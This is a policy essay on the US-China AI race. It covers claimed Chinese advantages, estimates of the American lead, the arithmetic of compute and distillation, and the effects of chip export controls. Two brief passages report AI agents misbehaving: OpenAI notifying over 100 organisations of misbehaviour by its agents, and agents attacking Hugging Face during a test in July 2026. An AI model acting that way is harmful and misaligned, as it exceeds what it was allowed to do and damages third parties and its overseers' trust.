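Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that the race with China is exaggerated. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that officials want the largest lead they can get.

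Evaluations have put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they have not recovered from the shock of DeepSeek's R1 and suspect China has some advantage that standard AI benchmarks do not measure. She thinks the size of the lead they want depends on how threatened they feel, and she calls the resulting objection to regulation "but China".

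This is a problem for Amodei's plan to use part of a longer lead for safety. If the measured lead is eight months but officials subtract eight months for advantages they fear China is hiding, they will think they have no time to spare. Restrictions that add four months to the lead will make them more willing to slow down only if they don't also subtract more.

Such fears aren't unreasonable in themselves, since R1 surprised many American observers. Qian therefore examines six advantages China is supposed to have. Three of them, talent, electricity and data, go into making AI. The other three concern its use: commercial success, the adoption of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people who claim these advantages often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements or generalize from a few examples.

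### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that most Chinese AI researchers in the United States do not return to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Some prominent researchers have returned, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. China also has a large pool of science graduates, but its companies pay roughly an eighth of what American laboratories do and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

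The figure of 87 covers only people who had already moved by 2019 and leaves out the growing number who never leave China. The staff numbers could support either side, because DeepSeek came close to American models with far fewer people. *Topology of "China AI"* instead places China's advantage in the huge workforce that lays fibre-optic cable, builds data centres and runs networks. Those workers help a country deploy AI quickly, but they can't make up for missing chips. Qian has stronger grounds for the narrower conclusion that even if researchers did start leaving the United States, too few would go during a slowdown to change progress at the frontier.

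China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Dan Wang, in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that China has built nearly 2,000 gigawatts of new capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Qian replies that China has less electricity per person, that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply, and that power does little for AI without advanced chips and memory. The per-person figure matters little, because the government can direct new supply to data centres however much households use. The shortage of chips is a much stronger objection, and The Freedom Frequency puts American compute at roughly seven times China's.

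Qian's reassurance about electricity holds only while China's chip shortage lasts. Wang writes that China would have almost every other advantage if it learned to make leading chips or persuaded Washington to relent on export controls. The reassurance therefore depends partly on those controls, and it is more convincing for a one-year slowdown than for a ten-year one.

Qian disputes the claim that state surveillance and closed Chinese platforms give Chinese developers data that Americans can't get. Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of text, most of it from the internet. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data from their own platforms, so Qian concludes that laboratories in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet.

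Developers then post-train the model, using specialised examples and feedback to improve particular skills, and raw data is much less useful for this. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 to 7 percent. China's industry for post-training data is at a very early stage, and its laboratories still buy specialised data. They can also get data through distillation, but that data comes from American models. China's factories may give it a real advantage in data for robots, which matters more if, as some Chinese researchers believe, combining AI with robotics is the better route to general intelligence.

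### Sales, open weights and diffusion

People who make the claims about use accept that the United States is ahead at the frontier. They worry that China is better at everything else, so a slowdown would take away the United States' one advantage. Qian's general objection is that many of these areas have little bearing on frontier progress and that claims about them are often misleading. This objection is stronger against some claims than others.

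The view that the race is exaggerated is weakest on commercial competition. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that China is reducing the profits of premium AI by offering cheap models that are good enough for mass use. American laboratories pay for training partly out of revenue, so lost sales could eventually slow them. A pause could make this worse, because customers would have less reason to pay extra for American models if Chinese ones caught up.

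The evidence on open weights is stronger than Qian's objection might suggest, but it concerns influence abroad more than progress in AI. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a Stanford analysis found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models (existing models that developers have trained further) were based on Chinese ones. The 17.1 percent is far below the 41 percent that Kumari reports for 2025, so the result depends heavily on the period and the method of counting. These figures exclude closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

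Some of the users are important, however. The Japanese company Rakuten built its AI 3.0 model on DeepSeek V3 with partial funding from the Japanese government, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and control.

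Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that each country leads for different users. For an organisation that needs to run a strong model on its own computers, without the developer's permission, a Chinese model may be the only option. American companies could compete for those users by publishing more open models, even while they delayed their most advanced closed ones.

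The last claim is that China will gain more from AI because it will adopt the technology faster across its economy. According to a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, this requires local governments that follow central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to put robots and AI agents on the factory floor, and a large home market. Mint's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* questions whether China can do this, because the Communist Party controls the courts, banks and private firms, and demand is weak. The article also claims that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, which is doubtful because few people in Britain could vote when its industrial revolution began.

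China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027. The target shows the government's ambition to spread AI, but it is poor evidence of how widely AI is used. Delaying the next frontier model would not stop an American hospital or factory from adopting the current one, so diffusion is a reason to help businesses use AI and has little to do with how fast laboratories should build it.

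### The dangers of talking about a race

Researchers were worrying about race rhetoric before Washington restricted chip sales to China as a whole. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict could grow, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. They thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) went further and said that, in practice, an AI race had long been under way.

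Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, later made a stronger claim in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The paper examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to secure lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the current race is mainly between US-based companies.

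Much of the promotion of the idea that the US is racing China came from the technology industry, through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The industry's stake in the argument does not make it false, and the same is true of OpenAI's stake in its proposals to the White House. But if the companies moving fastest are all American, American law could slow them all at once, and the main obstacle would be the belief that China was racing too.

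### What China's leaders are aiming for

In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but leadership could mean several things. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Beijing puts long-term development first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, likewise thinks that Beijing wants the world to adopt its systems and so favours models that are cheap, open and easy to export.

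Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 partly supports this view. He called for openness and sharing, but also for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) connects this combination to Xi's long-standing formula that development and security depend on each other. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

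Chinese companies are less restrained than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. The day before Xi's speech, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced model on a well-known leaderboard for coding websites and apps, a first for a Chinese company, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). So at least some Chinese developers are competing at the frontier, but this does not show that the state is directing a race to superintelligence.

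It is also unclear how much of China's emphasis on cheap models is a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A developer short of chips has to use them efficiently, but might pursue the most powerful model possible if it had more.

### If AI proves decisive

Beijing could change its aims if AI began to bring lasting military or economic power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the lack of the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race as evidence that the US and China are not yet racing. That evidence may be weakening, since the Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026, according to the Sinica Podcast, that Chinese regulators were discussing tighter export controls on AI models and chips with the country's largest technology companies. ChinaTalk's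 *Kimi and Xi* describes scenarios ranging from letting open releases continue to full nationalisation.

Those who think the race is exaggerated reply that American behaviour will help determine whether this happens. The Harvard commentary says that export controls have already created an acute "sense of urgency" in China. They can also argue that the United States would have some warning, because a crash programme would need enormous numbers of chips and new data centres, which are hard to hide. But the warning might be short if the government took over laboratories that were already close to the frontier.

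### Military strength without a frontier lead

An army can gain a great deal from AI that is far behind the frontier. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it needs only a small model, and the number of drones may matter more than the quality of the software. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI to the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology, and predicted many arms races instead of a single contest between the United States and China. A country that trails on Qian's measures could therefore be ahead in some weapons.

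This also weakens the case against pacing. If factories and drones decide a war, delaying a frontier model would do the United States little military harm. The delay would do the most harm where the frontier model is itself the weapon, as in cyberattacks, and there the measured American lead matters directly. A Lawfare article also objects to the idea of winning, arguing that military AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what others learn. That objection is weaker if AI begins to improve itself.

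### Mistaken beliefs with real effects

Even if the race was not real at first, Chinese leaders can see American officials promising to win it and restricting China's access to chips. They may then decide to race, whatever they originally wanted. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that American talk of dominance raises the risk if Beijing believes it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues can reply that this is why the rhetoric matters. But milder rhetoric would probably not reassure Beijing while the chip controls remained, and American officials would want evidence that China was not racing before they lifted the controls.

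Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, avoids this deadlock by separating whether people are racing from whether they should. She accepts that companies are moving fast and say they are racing, but argues that moving fast is not clearly good for them, even if they are selfish. On that view, the United States could have reason to hold back even without knowing what China wants. Whether it does depends on how much a delay would improve safety and how much of the US lead it would use up.

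## How large the American lead is and what slowing down would cost

The cost of a slowdown depends partly on how long the American lead is. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said the lead might grow to nine months. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, while a White House adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things.

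### Why the measurements differ

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models, the strongest of which are now mostly Chinese, seem to be closer. According to Epoch AI, they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But they have also scored an average of 8 points lower on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months.

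Both figures can be right. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first reached the current Chinese level. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to reach the current American level. The two can differ because performance jumps when companies release new models. Suppose the best American model scored 150 until four months ago, when a new one scored 160. A Chinese model that scores 152 today has a backward-looking gap of four months, but its forward-looking gap is however long it takes to gain another 8 points.

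The UK's AI Security Institute also measured the past gap, but only on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Cyber skills matter a great deal for security, but the result provides little evidence of how far behind Chinese models are in other fields.

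According to War on the Rocks, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives those ratings as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two of them is meaningful. A 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Expressing the difference as a percentage of the ratings is misleading, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. The difference can't be converted into months either, and people voting on everyday questions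 may not notice an advantage that appears only in long, difficult tasks.

Results on public benchmarks may not carry over to other work, partly because developers know what the tests look like and can train for them. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which its developer, Moonshot, published results, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, scaling01 found. It also topped a coding leaderboard. But a joint American and British assessment found that it performed significantly worse than the newest American models on cyber tasks, according to Heffernan. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an estimate that China was still six to eight months behind.

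Organisations that compare models also change their methods. In late November the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index and the best Chinese model scored 47, Tom's Hardware reports. Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, so part of the change in the gap since the summer may come from the test. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November. Scores from different versions of an index are therefore a poor guide to whether the gap is growing.

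All the estimates in months date models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, whereas there is some evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's article on the effects of an American slowdown therefore adds two months to the lead, which would make it about nine months. The two months are the writer's own estimate, since outsiders can't see when companies finish their models.

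### How much of the lead comes from compute

The American lead could change in size if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities Chinese companies build with their own chips, staff and data from those they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training material and espionage. A slowdown would affect the derived capabilities much more than the ones Chinese companies build themselves.

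The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over Chinese AI developers by about 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk's description of the method, the leading American developers have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The Institute's evidence for the effect of distillation is scarce, and includes DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

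Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. A compute advantage of R to 1 then gives a lead of

3.25 × log₂ R months.

By this rule, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the seven-month lag that Epoch observes. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because, according to Heffernan, the Institute used Epoch's index to work out what compute is worth.

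Distillation is one form of drafting, ChinaTalk's term for all the ways a developer saves time and money by following a leader. A follower can copy methods the leader has already proved, or buy the same training data and practice environments months later at a much lower price. It can also hire people who know the leader's techniques, or steal the techniques. ChinaTalk's writer therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a lower estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who says a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. That implies distillation is worth a little less than three to six months.

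Chinese developers could also be keeping up through greater efficiency. Epoch AI describes three ways a developer with little compute could do this: invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy its rivals' methods, or learn from its rivals' models. Faster invention is unlikely to explain much, because companies with more compute can run more experiments. Copying a method doesn't remove the leader's advantage, since the leader can use the same method on more chips. Learning from a stronger model can have a large effect. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

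The 13-month estimate also depends on the 16-to-1 ratio, and other analysts use ratios that count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. The table applies the same rule to several ratios.

| American advantage | What the ratio counts | Source of the ratio | Lead by the rule above |
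|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours | 18 months |
| 16 to 1 | Compute that the leading developers can use, including rented chips | Institute for Progress | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | AI compute available to each country | Parrack | 10 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American developer against a Chinese counterpart | Parrack | 6 months |

Only the 13-month lead is the Institute's estimate; the others are arithmetic. If 3.5 to 1 is the right comparison, compute alone explains a lead of about six months. Epoch observes roughly the same lead, so drafting behind American developers would explain little of it, and Chinese developers would have little reason to slow down when American ones did. The ratios of 16 and 3.5 are also hard to reconcile, because China has about as many leading developers as the United States. The case that the United States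 could slow down without losing much of its lead would be stronger if the two organisations published a shared count.

Anthropic has claimed that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation. The lower figure fits the Institute's estimate, but by the rule above, a 24-month lead would take about 170 times as much compute.

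Some estimates use months to measure delays in compute rather than capability. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates how much the November 2026 rule on renting chips would delay Chinese developers in reaching a given amount of compute. It also estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. By the conversion rule above, losing all of that would set China's capability back by only about two months. The six months in the article's title therefore can't be added to Epoch's seven, because the two figures measure different things.

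### Limiting compute or automated research

ChinaTalk's article on slowdowns considers two kinds. In one, the government limits what companies use to build models, such as compute or the AI systems that do research for them. If the government halved American developers' compute, they would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months of lead. This is simple arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability continues, that every doubling is worth the same, that the cut applies to all American frontier developers, and that Chinese compute doesn't change as a result. The loss would build up gradually, as each new model turned out weaker than it would otherwise have been.

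The remaining lead would depend on how much drafting helps. Without drafting, halving American compute would reduce the lead from 13 months to 9.75. If drafting always recovers 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. If drafting always recovers half the gap, the actual lead would fall only to 4.9 months. The second assumption is more plausible when the gap is small, because a company that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

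*The Imitation Trap*, from AI Under Heaven, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. It cites a Chinese news outlet that paraphrased him as telling them that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. The Information reported a different motive for the ban, to avoid angering the White House.

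A fixed cap on American compute would shorten the American lead by more than a single halving would. Each time Chinese compute doubled while American compute stayed the same, the United States would lose another 3.25 months. Two doublings would eliminate a lead of 6.5 months if drafting kept its full value. A government could avoid this by letting the cap rise as Chinese compute grew.

Parrack instead calculates how pacing would affect research speed, defining pacing as limiting research and development while companies continue to deploy AI. With 3.5 times as much compute, an American developer might do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't divide all their work into parallel tasks. These figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so halving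 the American developer's compute would still leave it about 1.3 times as fast. This comparison leaves out drafting, which would help the Chinese developer.

The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate. The figure of 3.25 months per doubling is based on years when people did most of the research. If AI systems now do much more of it, a company that couldn't use them might fall behind faster than that figure implies.

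Parrack also thinks pacing might slow overall progress little or not at all, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace would have saved time only if it had prevented these setbacks.

A ChinaTalk article concludes that limits on compute or research methods would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. If so, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives another reason to think so. It describes a Chinese plan to spend about ten years catching up in chip production and to compete through applications, accepting that China's models may lag. A government following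 that plan would have less reason to start a crash programme if the United States slowed down, though it could change its mind if overtaking looked easy.

### Testing for longer before release

In the other kind of slowdown, companies develop models as fast as before but test them for longer before releasing them. Chinese developers also wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap may not change much.

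Suppose, for example, that an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March. A Chinese company learns from it and has an equal model by October, seven months after the release. Without the American model to learn from, the Chinese company would have finished the following February, 13 months after the American company did.

Now suppose the American company tests the model for six more months and releases it in September. The release comes too late to help the Chinese company much, so the Chinese company finishes its own model the following February. The American lead has grown from nine months to 13 if it is measured from the day the American company finished its model, but has shrunk from seven months to five if it is measured from public release. Officials who looked only at public models would think the delay had helped China.

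The timeline exaggerates the effect, because the Chinese company could still learn from older models. ChinaTalk concludes more cautiously that longer testing would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

This result depends on companies keeping unreleased models secure. If spies stole the weights during testing, Chinese developers could learn from the model before American customers did. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, says American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, and argues that pacing would give them time to improve. Chinese developers could also continue to buy training data and copy published methods, and some may depend on distillation less than others. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects that Americans increasingly accuse the whole country of distilling, although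 Anthropic's February report named three companies.

Longer testing also improves safety less than pacing does. It can reduce misuse by customers, but companies would still build and use more dangerous models internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

American companies would lose some revenue while they waited. Customers might turn to Chinese open-weight models, since K3 performed near the frontier and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios. A ChinaTalk article predicts that American companies would lose sales, but probably not all of them to Chinese companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, 80,000 Hours reports, so even modest gains would matter more to them than to the American companies.

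### Three objections to slowing down alone

Parrack considers three ways in which the American advantage in compute could fail to protect a slowdown.

**China might pool its compute while American companies could not.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China had access to enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 processors. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run.

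Parrack replies that if China put half its compute into research and development, each American frontier developer could match that with a small fraction of its own compute. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and one American company holds a fifth of the American total, or 1.8 units. Matching half of China's compute would take 28 percent of the company's supply, which is feasible but not a small fraction. If China pooled all its compute, the company would have only 1.8 times as much, a lead of less than three months by the rule above. So pooling could remove most of the American lead.

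Pooling chips would be difficult for China, however. Companies would have to give up chips that serve their customers, and engineers would have to combine chips from many sites. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of processors by 2030, which would make it harder for a pooled Chinese project to keep up.

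Export controls might fail, which would seriously damage Parrack's case because it rests on compute. Doubling Chinese compute would shorten the American lead as much as halving American compute. The Chinese supply could change quickly. According to ChinaTalk's article on remote access, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for data centres in South-east Asia, roughly as much compute as China rents in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have increased China's compute for frontier training by about a third and shortened the American lead by about 1.3 months.

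The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the compute gap to stay about the same if Washington closes loopholes, even as China makes more of its own chips. Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the group tentatively estimates that they pay 60 percent more for the same compute. Together, these figures mean they bought less than a sixth as much compute.

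Parrack suggests that American developers could cap their research compute relative to China's, for example at twice the Chinese level. That would protect the lead if the controls failed, because the cap would rise as Chinese compute grew. It would work only if Washington could estimate how much compute Chinese companies were using for research.

The United States might lose its lead by accident. A government that relied on Epoch's average lead of seven months might think it could safely give up five months of it. If the actual lead at the time were four months, China would end up a month ahead.

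Parrack points out that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI systems as China, and so could use several for defence against every Chinese one used for attack. An American developer could also speed up again. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months.

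This reassurance is weaker if AI systems come to do most AI research, because even a small Chinese lead could then grow despite the American advantage in chips. Having more defenders would also help little if none of them could find the weaknesses that a better attacking model found. The risk of accidentally losing the lead is therefore a stronger objection to a long slowdown than to a delay of a month or two.

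### What would settle the dispute

The dispute is mainly about whether Chinese progress slows when Chinese developers have less American work to learn from. By October 2026 Anthropic had tightened its defences against distillation, and OpenAI has taken similar steps. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences work, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. If the lag stays near seven months, learning from American work helps less than the Institute thinks, and Chinese developers would probably keep advancing during an American slowdown. Tom's Hardware's nine-month figure is a projection, so it doesn't answer the question.

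The new rule on renting chips complicates the test because it could also slow Chinese developers. Comparing the lag in mathematics with the lag in coding would help separate the two causes. ChinaTalk explains that a company can hide its model's reasoning, which protects much of what a rival could learn from a mathematics answer. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still see each action it takes. If the defences are slowing Chinese developers, the lag should grow more in mathematics than in coding, whereas a chip shortage would probably affect both.

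Evaluators would have to use tests that developers had not seen. They would also need to date models from the end of training, because otherwise an American company that delayed a release would appear to be losing ground.

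## Whether restrictions on chips and models slow Chinese developers

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had fully released the month before. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. The United States had already been restricting China's access to advanced chips for more than two years, and both supporters and opponents of the restrictions cited R1 as evidence for their position.

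### What R1 showed

DeepSeek made R1 by further training an earlier model, V3. It reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about eight weeks of continuous use. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. These figures exclude staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

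Nvidia had designed the H800, a chip with slower connections, to comply with the 2022 rules. Opponents thought the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly reached the frontier cheaply on deliberately weakened hardware. Supporters pointed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had told a Chinese technology publication in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Amodei argued soon after the release that training costs were falling across the industry, and that V3 cost about as much as the trend predicted.

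DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that the 2022 controls did not keep Chinese companies far from the frontier, but poor evidence about later controls. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and buyers could keep using them after Washington banned further sales. A ban on new chips hurts a developer only once it needs more chips than it has, so the effect on its models can take a year or two to appear.

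R1 also does not show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. According to Just Security, it later became clear that engineering alone did not explain China's apparent efficiency gains. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers had told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though V3's training data came from the web and so included some AI-written text.

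### Nvidia's lost sales and Huawei's output

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the new licence requirement stopped sales. Washington let the H20 back into China that summer, but Beijing told companies to avoid it, and in the quarter that ended in October Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth.

The January 2026 decision to consider sales of the more powerful H200 seems to have changed little. In May Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In November Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed products to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026).

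IDC, a market research firm, found a smaller fall. According to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), it counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier but still 34 percent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. IDC's count may include older or weaker chips, whereas Huang's earlier claim of a zero share covered only advanced ones. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, this is the company's own estimate and he gave no figures.

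Chip counts understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. It also estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a seventh that of the newer B300. Combining these differences gives Nvidia roughly 25 times as much total computing power.

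Even if all of Huawei's 1.5 million chips were Ascend 950s, they would equal only about 750,000 H100s. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for without success would have supplied about one and a half times as much compute as Huawei's output for the year. One US licensing decision can therefore change Chinese developers' compute supply by more than Huawei produces in a year.

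Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing. American controls restrict sales to China of the lithography machines that print the densest circuits, so SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, cannot fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC can. Somala and Bye expect China to have no such machines of its own until after 2030. Heffernan cites an estimate by CNAS, an American think tank, that only 26 percent of SMIC's most advanced mass-produced chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

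Huawei compensates by linking more chips together and plans systems of 8,192 chips. But chips far apart in such a system exchange data more slowly, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Their forecast suggests that the controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed China more durably than the controls on the chips themselves.

Xu also says that Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale, because demand at home already exceeds what it can make. At least for the next few years, this weakens Huang's warning that the controls are helping Huawei spread its standards abroad.

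Huawei's chips do better at inference, which means running a finished model for users. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published two hours of data from its own service. An Ascend 950DT earned $17.60 an hour and an Nvidia Blackwell chip $47.50, so one Blackwell earned as much as about 2.7 Ascends. Liang's earlier rule of thumb was four. Nobody has independently checked the data, and DeepSeek tuned its software closely to Huawei's hardware, which other companies might find hard to copy.

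Cheaper domestic inference could also help with training, since a company that serves customers on Huawei's Ascend chips can use more of its Nvidia chips to build models. Training on Ascends has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on them, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker thinks large-scale pretraining still needs the best overseas compute.

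### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also obtain banned chips through smuggling. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The median estimate would be a small part of China's total supply, but nearly 70 times the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3's final training run.

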